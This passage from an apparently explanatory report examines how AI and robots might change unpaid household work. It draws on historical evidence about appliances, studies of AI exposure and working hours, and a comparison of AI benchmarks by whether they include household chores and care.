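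A rise or fall in GDP growth over the next decade will be hard to interpret without time-use data. GDP growth will understate growth in total production, paid and unpaid, if chatbots lead people to do at home what they used to pay for, and overstate it if chatbots free carers to take jobs.

### Better quality

All the dollar estimates based on time leave out improvements in quality. Healthier dinners that take as long to cook add nothing to Google's figure, because they save no time, or to the household accounts, because the hours and the wage are unchanged. Iscenko and colleagues expect many of AI's benefits at home to be improvements in quality, and they call time saved a "flawed" measure.

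Quality can also fall. If a mother has a chatbot write her son's bedtime stories and he enjoys them less, the method still counts the ten minutes she saves as a full gain. A wrong answer about a medicine could harm a family far more than the time saved helps it.

The Stanford survey does better on this point because users can consider quality when they decide what a chatbot is worth to them. But they can include only the effects they notice, and someone who sees a doctor early because of a chatbot's advice may never know what that advice was worth.

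Some private gains come at someone else's expense. If a chatbot finds a $500 tax credit that a family had missed, the family gains $500 and the government loses it. The family might include that money in its answer to the survey, but the country gains only to the extent that the family needs it more.

### Lost income for service workers

Neither Google's estimate nor the Stanford figure subtracts what workers lose when households stop buying their services. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say theirs is not a full welfare analysis, because it leaves out gains and losses to producers and wider effects such as the loss of expertise.

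In the probate example, an estimate based only on the family would show a gain of £11,400 whether or not the lawyers found other work.

The effect on welfare also depends on who loses income. A lawyer who does less probate probably has savings and other clients, but a tutor who loses half her pupils to a free app may not. If she earns less than the families who stop hiring her, £1,000 is worth more to her than to them. Adding up gains and losses in pounds counts that £1,000 equally for both, so the total could rise while the people who most need the money become worse off.

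### The worth of leisure

People who save time at home may use it to rest, which neither GDP nor extended output counts. Broader measures of welfare can include leisure. In a comment that Iscenko and colleagues published with their study, Coyle cites a 2016 paper by Charles Jones and Peter Klenow, which combined consumption with leisure, life expectancy and inequality to compare living standards across countries. GDP per head is higher in the United States than in France or Germany, but Coyle notes that the gap overstates the difference in living standards because people in France and Germany have more leisure.

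The same reasoning applies to time saved with AI. Suppose AI saves a woman two hours a week on household paperwork, and she could spend them working for $20 an hour after tax. If she takes the work, she earns $2,080 a year and GDP rises. If she rests instead, GDP doesn't change, but resting must be worth at least $2,080 to her, or she would have taken the work. At Google's wage of $12.02, the same hours would be valued at only $1,250.

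This argument works only if she had the choice. Many employees can't add two hours to their week, and a retired man may have no job to go to. Their free time still has value, but wages don't measure it. People may also value the first free hour in a crowded week much more than the fifth in an empty one.

Any welfare measure that includes leisure has to separate it from housework. If economists counted all time outside paid work as leisure, the measure would not change when AI let someone spend an hour reading instead of ironing.

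## Who would gain the time, and what would they do with it?

If AI cut everyone's unpaid work by the same proportion, women would gain more time than men because they do more of it. It is less clear whether they would keep that time. Household appliances are the best historical comparison, and researchers still disagree about what happened to the hours that washing machines and vacuum cleaners saved. AI is also changing paid jobs, which affects how couples divide the work at home.

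### How much time did appliances save?

*Engines of Liberation* (Greenwood, Seshadri and Yorukoglu, 2005) argues that appliances freed women from the home. It cites as evidence a 1945–46 test in which the US rural electrification agency timed farm women doing laundry. Without electricity, one woman took about four hours to wash a 38-pound load and four and a half to iron it. With an electric washer, dryer and iron, she washed it in 41 minutes and ironed it in an hour and three-quarters, 71% less time in total.

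Automation scores hold the task fixed in the same way, but people can also respond to a faster machine by doing more:

new hours = old hours × (growth in output ÷ growth in output per hour)

The farm woman did about three and a half times as much laundry per hour. She saved six hours a load if her family changed clothes as often as before, but no time if the family began to wash three and a half times as much.

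Ruth Schwartz Cowan argued in *More Work for Mother* (1983) that families mostly responded to labor-saving appliances by doing more housework. *Less Work For Mother?*, a shorter version of her argument in Invention & Technology, reports that women spent 5.8 hours a week on laundry in 1925 and 6.2 in 1964. By the 1980s the average housewife washed about ten times as much, by weight, as her mother had. Men had given up detachable collars and cuffs, so the whole shirt needed washing, and teenagers changed their underwear daily instead of weekly.

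The article describes two other ways in which labour-saving technology added to housework:

- **Lost help.** The United States had about 91 domestic servants per 1,000 households in 1910 and 58 in 1920. Many housewives were vacuuming rooms that a maid used to sweep. Electric washers also drove out laundresses and commercial laundries.
- **New chores.** Once families had cars, shops stopped delivering and doctors stopped visiting. By 1974 women spent about one working day a week driving and shopping, compared with less than two hours in the 1920s.

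AI could add chores in similar ways. For example, a family might use it to handle probate themselves instead of hiring a lawyer. Insurers might also ask for longer forms if they came to expect every customer to have an AI assistant, much as doctors came to expect patients with cars to travel to them.

### Why the totals disagree

Greenwood and colleagues report that the average household's housework fell from 58 hours a week in 1900 to 18 in 1975. Cowan reports that housewives did 50 to 60 hours a week both early in the century and half a century later. Much of the gap arises because the 18 hours cover only meals, laundry and cleaning, while Cowan also counts shopping and driving.

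Cowan's figure also describes full-time housewives, a group that shrank. Employed wives did about 35 hours of housework a week. The share of married women in the labour force rose from 24.8% in 1950 to 50.1% in 1980. Even if housewives had stayed at 55 hours and employed wives at 35, that shift would have cut the average for all wives from 50 hours to 45. The women with the least to do at home may have been the most likely to take jobs, which would keep the housewives' average high.

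The economist Valerie Ramey avoided both problems by counting everybody's time and using a broad definition that includes shopping, managing money and care. In *Housewives rescued from washing-day drudgery*, the sociologist Allison Daminger calls Ramey's estimates the most comprehensive she has seen. They show household work per person rising by about two hours a week over the twentieth century. In her 2009 article, Ramey estimates that between 1900 and 2005 household work fell by about 18 hours a week for women of prime working age and rose by about 13 for men.

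Housework may have become more equally divided as appliances spread, but Ramey's totals can't show whether the appliances caused the change. *Women Have Always Worked More Than Men*, from Economist Writing Every Day, extends the series to 2023 and finds that women still do more total work than men, counting both paid and unpaid hours.

These long-run totals don't show which households owned which machines. Bittman, Rice and Wajcman (2004), in *Appliances and their impact*, used a 1997 Australian survey that collected both time diaries and a list of each home's appliances. They found that appliances rarely reduced women's unpaid work, and that some were associated with more of it.

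In *Domestic equipment does not increase domestic work*, Gershuny (2004) replied that they had mistaken differences between households for the effects of machines. A family with four children is more likely than a childless couple to own a tumble dryer, and it also does more laundry, so comparing the two would make the dryer look like the cause of the extra work. To measure the dryer's effect, researchers would need to follow the same family before and after it bought one. This strong objection applies equally to comparisons between people who use AI at home and people who don't.

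A later study, *Housework now takes much less time*, compares diaries from US rural women over 85 years. Time spent cooking and cleaning fell throughout, partly offset by more childcare and shopping. Most of the change came from women in the same circumstances spending their time differently, rather than from changes in circumstances such as smaller families and more paid jobs. The study attributes some of this to labour-saving technology, but ready meals and lower standards could also have contributed, and the method can't show how much was due to the technology.

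Appliances probably cut the time spent on the chores they were designed for, but families used some of the time saved to live more cleanly and be with their children more. Daminger notes that nobody has proved that appliances caused the higher standards of cleanliness that came with them, so Cowan's mechanism is plausible but not settled.

### Did women use the time for paid work?

Suppose a woman is awake for 112 hours a week and does all 58 hours of her household's housework. If she takes a 40-hour job, she has 14 hours left for everything else. If she had the same job but only 18 hours of housework, she would have 54 hours left.

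In Greenwood and colleagues' model, each household decides whether to buy the new appliances and whether the wife takes a job. When appliance prices fall and the pay gap between women and men narrows as they did historically, married women's participation in paid work rises by 51 percentage points over the century. Cheaper appliances alone account for 28 points and the narrower pay gap alone for 10. The other 13 appear only when both change, because a woman with 58 hours of housework a week can't respond much to a better wage.

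The model assumes some of what Cowan disputes. In its main version, each technology takes a set number of hours, and the new one takes fewer, so a family can't use a washing machine to do far more laundry in the same time. A more flexible version attributes slightly more than half of the historical rise to appliances. The main version also assumes that husbands always have jobs and never do housework, so it can't show how couples share it.

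Evidence from real households gives the idea some support. *The Effect of Household Appliances on Female Labor Force Participation* uses US census data from 1960 and 1970 and concludes that appliances contributed to the rise in wives' employment in the 1960s. Because employed wives can more easily afford a dryer, it predicts a wife's ownership from the ownership rate among single women in her state. *Trade in Appliances, Household Production, and Labor Force Participation* (Medina, Sotelo and Velasquez, 2025) finds that women's labor force participation in Peru rose as imported appliances became cheaper, although other things were changing there too.

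Cowan accepts that appliances made it easier for women to take jobs, but thinks most went to work because they needed the money. She gives much of the credit to medicine. Before vaccines and antibiotics, a child with pneumonia might need six months of bed rest, and somebody had to stay at home.

Chatbots are unlikely to have that large an effect. Greenwood and colleagues' figures imply that the average household cut its housework by 40 hours a week. At the top of Google's assumed range for AI, each adult would save 53 minutes a week, so a couple would save less than a twentieth of those 40 hours. Hertog and colleagues' estimate of how many women could move into paid work depends on robots as well.

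### Who uses AI?

Women would lose their larger potential saving if far fewer of them used AI. To see how large the gap would have to be, suppose that everyone who uses AI saves the same proportion of their unpaid work. Women and men then save equal amounts in total when

women's adoption rate ÷ men's adoption rate = men's unpaid hours ÷ women's unpaid hours

| Population | Men's unpaid hours ÷ women's | Share of women who would have to use AI to match men's saving, if half of men did |
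|---|---|---|
| United States, 2025 | 0.66 | 33% |
| UK, ages 20–59, weekdays | 0.49 | 24% |
| World (ILO, 2018) | About 0.33 | 17% |
| Japan, ages 20–59, weekdays | 0.18 | 9% |

OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT use worldwide classified users by whether their first names were typically feminine or masculine. Feminine names made up 37% of the total in January 2024, or about 0.59 women for every man, and 52% in July 2025, by which time the gap had closed. The early 2024 gap was wide enough to cancel women's advantage in time gained if the ratio of women's to men's unpaid work matched the American figure, but not if it matched the British, Japanese or worldwide figures.

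Men and women may not save equal time even if equal numbers of them use chatbots, because women's extra hours include a lot of cleaning and laundry. In the 2025 US diaries, women do nearly three times as much cleaning and laundry as men. If chatbots saved no time on these chores and the same proportion of time on everything else, the US threshold would rise from 0.66 to 0.76. Women would still save more time than men at any adoption gap close to today's.

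The person who uses the chatbot may not be the one who saves the time. If a husband takes over planning the week's meals because ChatGPT makes it easy, his wife gains the hour she used to spend on it, but the use appears on his account. Adoption rates by sex therefore can't show how couples share the benefit.

Age may matter more than sex. In the same OpenAI study, people under 26 sent nearly half of all messages from adults. Most people that age have no children or frail parents to look after, so their heavy use of AI saves little unpaid work. The adults with the most to gain, such as a woman of 50 who cares for her father, are in older age groups, each of which sends fewer messages.

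The evidence on income is weaker. OpenAI found that use was growing fastest in the poorest countries, but that doesn't show whether poorer households within each country are catching up. It also found that educated people in well-paid professions were more likely to use ChatGPT for work, which gives them practice they can use at home. Bick and colleagues found that use at work was lowest in personal service jobs.

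Richer households bought appliances first, according to Greenwood and colleagues, and poorer ones waited for prices to fall. Poorer households can already afford to use free chatbots for paperwork and planning. Price would again be a barrier with robots that cook and clean, so the largest time savings could go first to families who can already pay a cleaner.

### Longer days in exposed jobs

Most people who use AI at home also have jobs that AI is changing. If those jobs take more hours, they can use up time that a chatbot saves on chores.

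Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Extended Workday*, studied American Time Use Survey diaries from 124,385 people aged 16 to 65 between 2004 and 2023, leaving out the technology sector. To measure exposure, they had a GPT model compare the tasks of each occupation with the most influential 1% of AI patents, and added up the similarity scores over five years. They then ranked occupations from 1 to 100 and compared people at the 25th and 75th percentiles:

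| Comparison | Paid work per week | Leisure per week |
|---|---|---|
| All occupations, 2004–2023 | +2.25 hours | −1.55 hours |
| Within the same occupation as its exposure rose | +1.15 hours | Lower |
| 2023 compared with 2022, using a separate measure of exposure to generative AI | +3.75 hours | −3.85 hours |

The lost leisure was mainly time spent socialising, relaxing or travelling, not screen time. Blank and Schubert infer the opposite for households that took up ChatGPT, whose leisure browsing grew.

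Jiang and colleagues offer three reasons why AI may not give workers more time off. First, AI makes an hour of work more productive, and hourly pay is higher in occupations that it complements. Second, it lets employers monitor staff more closely. After 2020, working hours rose in remote-capable jobs that were more exposed to AI surveillance, but not among the self-employed. Third, workers with little bargaining power can't take their share of the gain as time off.

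Changes in unpaid work were small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile was associated with about 15 minutes less housework and shopping a week and 12 minutes more childcare. The data are too imprecise to rule out a fall in housework of up to about 50 minutes.

Women's paid hours rose by about two hours a week more than men's, while men worked 4.55 more paid hours a week on average. Jiang and colleagues don't split unpaid work by sex, but if women add paid hours and do the same amount of housework, they have less free time. On this evidence, AI would make the division of paid work more equal while leaving women with most of the housework.

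Among people whose spouse already worked very long hours, higher exposure went with about two hours less paid work a week, although this result is only weakly significant. A likely reason is that somebody has to be at home. Husbands more often work the long hours, so wives may be more likely to cut back.

These effects seem too large for AI alone to have caused. If the share of ChatGPT users in 2023 was 30 percentage points higher in the exposed group than in the less exposed group, each of those extra users would have had to work 12.5 more hours a week to raise the group's average by 3.75 hours. A 30-point gap is a generous guess for ChatGPT's first year. Exposed jobs are often office jobs that people can do from home, so a change in remote work between 2022 and 2023 could also have affected the hours recorded in the diaries.

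In the long-run results, the measure may capture computerisation in general for 2000 to 2009, because the AI patents of those years were largely about interfaces, images and managing data. The survey also interviews different people each year, so it can't show how the same worker's day changed after AI arrived. The direction of the result deserves more weight than the number of hours.

### Robots at work and childcare at home

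Costanzo (2026), in *Industrial Automation and Intra-Household Labor Supply*, studies industrial robots, which mostly replace manual tasks done by men and so lower men's wages relative to women's. Costanzo finds the reverse of what standard economic theory predicts, which is that wives will then do more paid work and husbands more work at home.

The study covers couples with a child aged ten or under and at least one partner in work. Robot numbers aren't available for each area, so Costanzo estimates them by combining the area's 1990 mix of industries with the national growth of robots in each industry. Local firms might install robots for reasons that also affect family life, such as a shortage of workers, so Costanzo uses only the part of American robot growth that can be predicted from robot adoption in five European countries.

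For couples in which both partners work, one more robot per 1,000 workers changes the day as follows:

| Minutes per day | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Paid work | −15 | +18 |
| Childcare | +8 | −1 |
| Leisure | +11 | −12 |

All of these changes are statistically significant except the one in men's childcare. Costanzo attributes them to the breadwinner norm, the expectation that a husband should earn more than his wife. In this account, when robots push a couple towards equal pay, the wife cuts her hours and the husband works longer to keep earning more. Two findings fit this explanation. In areas where more people belong to conservative religious denominations, women in two-earner couples cut paid work by about 40 minutes a day, compared with 14 minutes elsewhere. People without a partner showed almost no change, which suggests that the effect comes from couples' decisions and not from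 shorter shifts.

The 26-minute difference between areas is only weakly significant, however, and conservative areas may differ in other ways, such as how easily parents can find paid childcare. Costanzo also multiplies the effects by about four, the typical spread in robot exposure between areas, which implies that women lose an hour of paid work a day out of an average of 132 minutes. That multiplier may be too large, because the estimates come from changes in exposure within each area over time, which are probably much smaller than the differences between a car-making region and a farming one.

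The childcare result is the least secure. When Costanzo also accounts for competition from Chinese imports, which hit many of the same places, the increase in women's childcare shrinks and is no longer statistically significant. The shifts in leisure remain. The drop in women's paid work stays about the same size but becomes less certain, and it is no longer significant for two-earner couples.

Taken at face value, the results imply that robots make the division of care slightly more traditional. Women in the study do about 64% of couples' childcare, and one more robot per 1,000 workers would raise that to about 66%. Costanzo doesn't report cooking or cleaning separately. The changes in the table imply that women lose a net total of only about four minutes a day from all other activities, including sleep, so any change in housework was probably small unless another activity offset it.

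### When AI changes one partner's pay

Generative AI, unlike industrial robots, tends to affect women's jobs more than men's. Its effect on couples therefore depends on whether it raises or lowers pay in those jobs.

Costanzo's data on couples' wages suggest what might happen either way. Wives do the most paid work when the two partners earn about the same per hour, and less when either one earns more. Their childcare follows the opposite pattern. Take an invented couple in which an office administrator and an electrician each earn $25 an hour:

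- If AI raises her pay to $30, the breadwinner norm could lead her to cut her hours.
- If AI lowers her pay to $20, the couple gives up less money when she is the one who stays at home with the children.

In both cases she would do more of the childcare. But the pattern comes from comparing different couples at one point in time, so it has the weakness that Gershuny found in the appliance study. Couples with unequal pay may differ in other ways, and a couple whose pay changes might not follow the same pattern.

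Jiang and colleagues, by contrast, found that hourly pay and women's working hours both rose in more exposed jobs. A raise could lead the administrator to work longer and the couple to pay for after-school care. That would move some childcare into GDP without changing how the couple shares the rest.

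## Do developers aim at the household work people want automated?

Developers aim at some of this work. Since 2021, robotics researchers have taken test tasks from time-use surveys, and in November 2026 OpenAI published a test of AI assistants based on what people said they would pay for help with in their own lives. But most tests of AI agents (systems that carry out a task in many steps, using software or a robot's arms) still use tasks from paid jobs, and the main household tests leave out hands-on care.

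One explanation is that companies automate work when doing so saves them wages, researchers test agents on tasks that companies pay for, and developers train models to do well on those tests, so unpaid work gets less effort. A further claim, with much weaker evidence, is that exposure indices and growth forecasts add to the bias by showing developers which work is lucrative to automate and omitting household work.

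### Why a wage bill attracts developers

If a firm pays a bookkeeper $1,000 a week and software can do half the work, the firm could save up to $500 a week and pay the developer out of that saving. If an AI assistant saves a mother five hours a week of planning and paperwork, that time is worth about $60 at Google's replacement wage of $12.02 an hour, but the family has no more money than before and has to pay for the assistant out of its existing income.

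Households can still be an attractive market because there are so many of them. But what a family will pay depends on its income as well as its need. A daughter who went part-time to look after her father, for example, may have more to gain from an assistant than most people but less money to spend on one.

This incentive does not depend on exposure indices. Economists leave unpaid work out of them because it has no wage, and developers may independently neglect it for the same reason.

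### Tests that start from paid jobs

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) fits the wage explanation best. It covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and, within each sector, the mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages. Workers in these 44 occupations together earn $3 trillion a year, and professionals from them wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work.

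Unpaid work could not pass the first step, because it isn't in GDP. If it were, household production would easily be large enough to count as a sector, but most of it would still fail the next step. An occupation counts as mostly digital only if at least 60% of its tasks are digital, and cooking, cleaning and bathing someone are physical. Paid cooks and cleaners fail for the same reason. Of the main household activities, only planning and paperwork would have a good chance of being included.

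Other researchers have since built on that selection. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) estimates how much economic value AI produces per unit of energy. It weights GDPval's tasks by each sector's share of GDP and then by employment, so sales and management get the largest weights.

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* from finished projects they bought from freelancers, mostly through the platform Upwork, along with the original instructions and the time and cost of the work. They excluded physical labour and anything that was hard to assess online. The final 240 projects cost $633 on average. A family photo book could qualify only if a freelance designer had been paid to make it.

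Some researchers object to choosing what AI should do by economic value, and ask workers instead. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks done on a computer. Workers were positive about automating 46.1% of the tasks, most often because it would free time for more valuable work.

Shao and colleagues also matched the tasks to companies backed by Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups. Of these matches, 41% were with tasks that workers had little wish to automate. The average number of companies per task was about the same for tasks that workers wanted automated and tasks they didn't, so workers' wishes do not seem to have guided the start-ups. The most heavily targeted occupations were in software and business analysis.

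Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *JobBench*, used this survey to build a test of AI agents. They argue that tests based on GDP frame AI as a replacement for people, and that researchers should instead test agents on the work people want to hand over. They kept occupations whose workers gave an average score above 3 out of 5 for wanting automation, then ranked those occupations by total wages to help choose which ones to use. A full-time carer has no occupation in the survey and so had no say in the selection.

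### OpenAI's test of everyday life

A year after GDPval, OpenAI built a test that starts from unpaid activities. *LifeVal* (Yang, Proehl and colleagues, 2026) takes its list of activities from ATUS and a similar international database, and leaves out paid work because GDPval already covers it.

They considered weighting each activity by the time people spend on it, which would most closely match how economists use wages and hours for jobs. They decided against it because a short task such as choosing health insurance can matter a great deal, while an assistant can do little to help with long ones such as sleep. Instead, they asked Americans to imagine a perfect digital assistant that gives advice and completes tasks online but does no physical work. For each activity, people gave the most they would have paid for the assistant's help throughout 2025.

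The answers add up to about $1.7 trillion a year across 148 types of activity:

| Category | Examples | Willingness to pay per year |
|---|---|---|
| Household activities and services | Managing money, arranging home repairs | $505 billion |
| Caring for and helping others | Home schooling, looking after an adult | $329 billion |
| Personal care | Banking, buying a home, using health services | $239 billion |
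| Education | Homework, research for a course | $190 billion |
| Volunteering | Teaching, computer work | $100 billion |
| Shopping | Groceries, comparing products | $81 billion |
| Everything else | Hobbies, job search, government services | About $300 billion |

Household activities, care and shopping make up just over half of the total, so unpaid work ranked first when OpenAI's researchers asked people what help they valued outside paid work.

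The total is too high to take literally, since it implies that the average person would pay about $6,400 a year, or $530 a month. Respondents valued each activity separately and saw at most 30, so nobody had to consider whether they could afford the whole set. More than half of the 3,837 people surveyed failed a check on attention or understanding, leaving 1,826. The Stanford survey, which asked people what they would accept to give up today's chatbots, arrived at $172 billion a year, a tenth as much, though those chatbots are not perfect.

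This kind of error matters less for choosing test tasks. Yang and colleagues assigned tasks to each activity in proportion to its share of the total, so the choice would not change if people overstated everything by the same factor.

Income has a larger effect on the average. Someone who can spare $2,000 for help with a parent's care adds 20 times as much to it as someone who can spare $100, even if the second person needs the help more. Yang and colleagues limited the most extreme answers, but willingness to pay still favours people with more money, much as wage weights favour well-paid jobs.

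LifeVal also shows that models do worse when they have to draw on earlier conversations, a weakness developers can miss if they test mainly on office tasks. GDPval gives the model all the background in the instructions, but an assistant at home often has to remember that one child is allergic to nuts or that a father hates morning appointments. OpenAI's researchers scored the models on 169 tasks against detailed criteria. The models met criteria that depended on facts from the person's earlier conversations 33% of the time, compared with 56% when the task description supplied the facts.

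### How robotics researchers chose household chores

For physical chores, researchers turned to time-use surveys earlier. *BEHAVIOR* (2021), a set of simulated household tasks for robots, took its 100 activities from ATUS. Its successor at Stanford, BEHAVIOR-1K, also asked people what they wanted. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *BEHAVIOR-1K*, built it in four steps:

1. They collected 540 activities from American, European and international time-use surveys, and added titles from WikiHow, a site of how-to articles, to capture jobs that people do rarely but need help with.
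2. They removed activities that their simulator couldn't handle, which left 2,090 candidates.
3. They asked American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform to score, from 1 to 10, how much they wanted a robot to do each activity for them. Each activity received 50 scores.
4. They kept the 909 activities with the highest scores and added 91 from the earlier version.

Li and colleagues report 1,461 respondents, but the full set of answers that researchers later released covers 1,949. Scores averaged 5.2 and ranged from 1.9 to 9.3. People most wanted robots for tedious jobs such as scrubbing the bathroom floor, and least wanted them for recreation such as playing games.

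The second step affects care most. Li and colleagues removed every activity that involves other people or live animals, so respondents were never asked whether they wanted a robot to dress a toddler or help a father out of the bath. The researchers did this because they couldn't simulate a squirming child well enough to test a robot on one, not because of anything to do with pay.

BEHAVIOR-1K selected chores by how much people wanted to be rid of them, without considering what it would cost to pay someone to do them. It is a strong counterexample to the idea that researchers ignore unpaid work because it has no market value.

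### Do people want to automate the chores that take longest?

*Why Automate This?* tests whether people most want robots to do the activities that take up the most time. It sorts the BEHAVIOR-1K activities into American Time Use Survey (ATUS) categories and ranks the categories by how much survey respondents wanted a robot to do them. It then compares this ranking with the time people spent on each category and the feelings people reported in the ATUS Well-Being Module.

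A rank correlation of 1 means that two lists have the same order, −1 means that one reverses the other, and 0 means that they are unrelated. An asterisk marks results that are statistically significant at the 5% level:

| Compared with wanting a robot | Everyone | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent | 0.03 | −0.09 | 0.03 |
| Happiness | −0.36* | −0.27 | −0.36* |
| Pain | 0.30* | −0.07 | 0.27 |
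| Stress | 0.22 | 0.32* | 0.02 |

People were more likely to want a robot for activities that brought little happiness or more pain, and women were more likely to want one for activities that caused more stress. The time people spent on an activity did not predict whether they wanted a robot to do it.

These links are modest. A correlation of −0.36 means the happiness ranking accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the robot ranking. The researchers tested seven measures in six groups of people, so about two of the 42 comparisons should look significant by chance, and six did. The happiness result is the most reliable, because low happiness went with wanting a robot in all six groups. The result for women's stress is less certain.

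The robot survey and the diaries also covered different people. The well-being ratings for ironing come only from people who ironed that day, and someone who hates ironing may never do it. The link between disliking a chore and wanting to hand it over could therefore be stronger than it appears in these figures.

Women and men also tend to want robots for each other's traditional chores. Men ranked laundry and sewing higher than women did, while women ranked repairs, lawn care, and heating and cooling higher. In general, the sex that spent relatively less time on an activity was keener to automate it. The researchers suggest that people may want someone or something else to do these jobs.

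A simple average of people's wishes is a doubtful guide to who would benefit from automation, because it gives the same weight to a man who never irons as to the woman who irons his shirts. In the robot survey, 55% of respondents were men. Researchers could ask only the people who do a chore about it, or report their answers separately.

### Three ways to rank chores

Developers who wanted to help at home would choose different chores depending on what they measured. Cooking is the clearest case. Of the 20 household activities in *Why Automate This?*, preparing food and drink takes the most time but is the one people least want a robot to do. People are relatively happy when they cook. Cleaning up afterwards ranks 18th for happiness and high among the chores people want a robot to do.

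Replacement cost can produce yet another order, because some chores cost more per hour to hire out than others. Take an invented man who likes cooking, dislikes repairs and hates washing up. The hours and wages are also invented:

| Chore | Hours a week | Hourly wage | Replacement cost | Rank by hours | Rank by cost | Rank by dislike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 7 | $18 | $126 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
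| Clearing up after meals | 3 | $16 | $48 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Repairs | 1 | $60 | $60 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

A developer who ranked one man's chores by hours or cost would build him a cooking robot, while one who asked him what he wanted automated would build a machine that clears the table and washes the pans. The generalist approach values every chore at the same wage, so ranking chores by cost gives the same order as ranking them by hours.

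Extended accounts are a poor guide to what to automate because they don't record which hours of household work people would be glad to lose. Meals are the largest item in these accounts, so even a perfect exposure index that included unpaid work would put a lot of weight on cooking.

Cooking may not belong in last place, however, because *Why Automate This?* averages the scores of more than 200 cooking activities, from everyday meals to large feasts. A parent might want to bake a birthday cake but automate a weekday dinner. Still, the low average fits the Japanese finding that most married people would not choose a home-cooking robot.

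### How well robots do the chores

People already buy robots for single chores, mainly vacuuming. Earlier research reviewed in *Why Automate This?* found that robot vacuum cleaners cut the time people spent cleaning, and that men and children started to help with the cleaning when their household got one. Robots for traditionally male chores such as lawn care have been less popular.

A robot that can do many different chores is much harder to build. The best recent evidence comes from Stanford's *2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge*, an annual contest in which teams control a simulated robot with wheels and two arms through 100 household tasks, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. A task counts as complete only if the robot meets every condition. If it puts away seven of ten groceries, for example, it gets a partial score of 0.7 but no completed task.

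| Entry | Tasks | Completed in full | Average score, including partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner in 2025 | 50 | 12.4% | 0.26 |
| The same team's main 2026 entry | 100 | 27.3% | 0.45 |
| Best system in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* | 100 | 45.4% | 0.64 |

The 2025 figures come from Robot Learning Collective, the winning team. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) describes the team's 2026 entry, and *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports the highest of the three results. The scores are not exactly comparable, because the 2025 score comes from hidden versions of the tasks and the highest 2026 score from public ones. But the 2026 contest also had twice as many tasks and a tighter time limit, so the improvement in one year is large.

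The 12.4% is also probably the source of the widely reported claim that robots fail at 88% of household tasks, since the two numbers add up to about 100%. If so, the 88% applies to the best simulated robot of 2025 and is already out of date.

Part of the improvement came from a model that nobody designed for housework. Larchenko and colleagues let GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model used to write software, control the robot directly on 14 tasks. It scored 0.64 on average, compared with 0.11 for the specialised robot model they had trained on human demonstrations. They chose these tasks because Astra had done better on them in trials, so the comparison overstates its general advantage.

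These tests took place in simulated houses with no toddlers or dogs, where a dropped glass has no consequences. Even there, the best of the three systems left more than half of its attempts unfinished. A family with such a robot would have to check every job, which could take as long as doing it themselves. For now, people can get a robot that vacuums the hall but not one that scrubs the bathroom.

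### What explains the pattern?

The tests differ in how their designers chose tasks, and this helps to separate the possible explanations:

| Test | Source of tasks | Basis for choosing | Unpaid work? | Physical work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Paid occupations | GDP, then total wages | No | No |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects | Work with a price | No | No |
| JobBench | Paid occupations | Workers' wishes, then total wages | No | No |
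| LifeVal | Time-use surveys | Willingness to pay | Yes | No |
| BEHAVIOR-1K | Time-use surveys and WikiHow | Wish for a robot | Yes | Yes, except care |

The lack of a wage can't be the deciding reason that tests leave out household work, because the last two tests cover unpaid work. Physical difficulty explains more of the gap. Four of the five tests leave out physical work whether or not anyone is paid for it, so they omit a hotel cleaner's work as well as a parent's.

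Wages also poorly explain which paid work researchers test. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) matched 43 tests of AI agents, containing 72,342 tasks, to American occupations. The tasks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which employs 7.6% of workers. Management pays far more in total and is 88% digital, but received only 1.4% of the tasks. Legal work, which is 70% digital, received 0.3%.

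Wang and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly choose tasks that are convenient to test, meaning easy to describe in words and to check. A computer can test a program by running it, but it is much harder to check whether a manager handled a dispute well or a living room is tidy enough for the people who live in it.

The household tests had to get around this. For BEHAVIOR-1K, people wrote each goal as a set of conditions that a simulator can check, such as whether the food is cooked and on the plate. For LifeVal, people wrote tasks they had done in their own lives, along with the marking criteria. Both approaches take a lot of effort, which would hold back tests of unpaid work even if developers cared about it as much as paid work.

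Some of the 43 tests also cover household errands. WebShop consists of 12,251 online shopping tasks, and TravelPlanner has 1,000 trips to plan. Shopping for your own family is unpaid work, but Wang and colleagues matched these tasks to paid occupations because their study is about jobs. Counting tests by occupation therefore understates how much attention developers give to household errands that people do online.

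Willingness to pay fits the recent change best. OpenAI sells subscriptions to individuals as well as businesses, so it has a reason to find out what help individuals would buy, and LifeVal is one way to do that. This gives developers a reason to work on help with insurance forms and home repairs, but much less reason to serve people who need help but can't pay, or to automate chores that require a robot.

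### Do exposure measures steer developers?

There is little direct evidence that developers aim at this work. The closest link is OpenAI's GDPval. Patwardhan and colleagues chose which jobs to test using O\*NET and an AI model that labeled each task as digital or not, much as Eloundou and colleagues labeled exposure. They borrowed this method from exposure research but did not choose tasks by exposure scores. They could have found the occupations with the largest wage bills in ordinary employment statistics.

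GDP and wage data did shape that test, so official statistics can influence what a developer measures. This doesn't show that they also influence what the developer builds. Wang and colleagues call tests a primary driver of agent development, which is plausible because developers train models on similar tasks and advertise the scores. But their data are counts of test tasks, which don't show how much developers spend on training for each kind of work. OpenAI also built LifeVal a year later, which suggests that a GDP-based test did not stop it from looking at the home.

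The claim that exposure measures cause developers to neglect unpaid work is therefore an inference. It would be stronger with evidence that developers had moved money towards high-exposure jobs after an index came out, or had dropped a household product because a forecast gave it no value, but none of these studies looks for such evidence.

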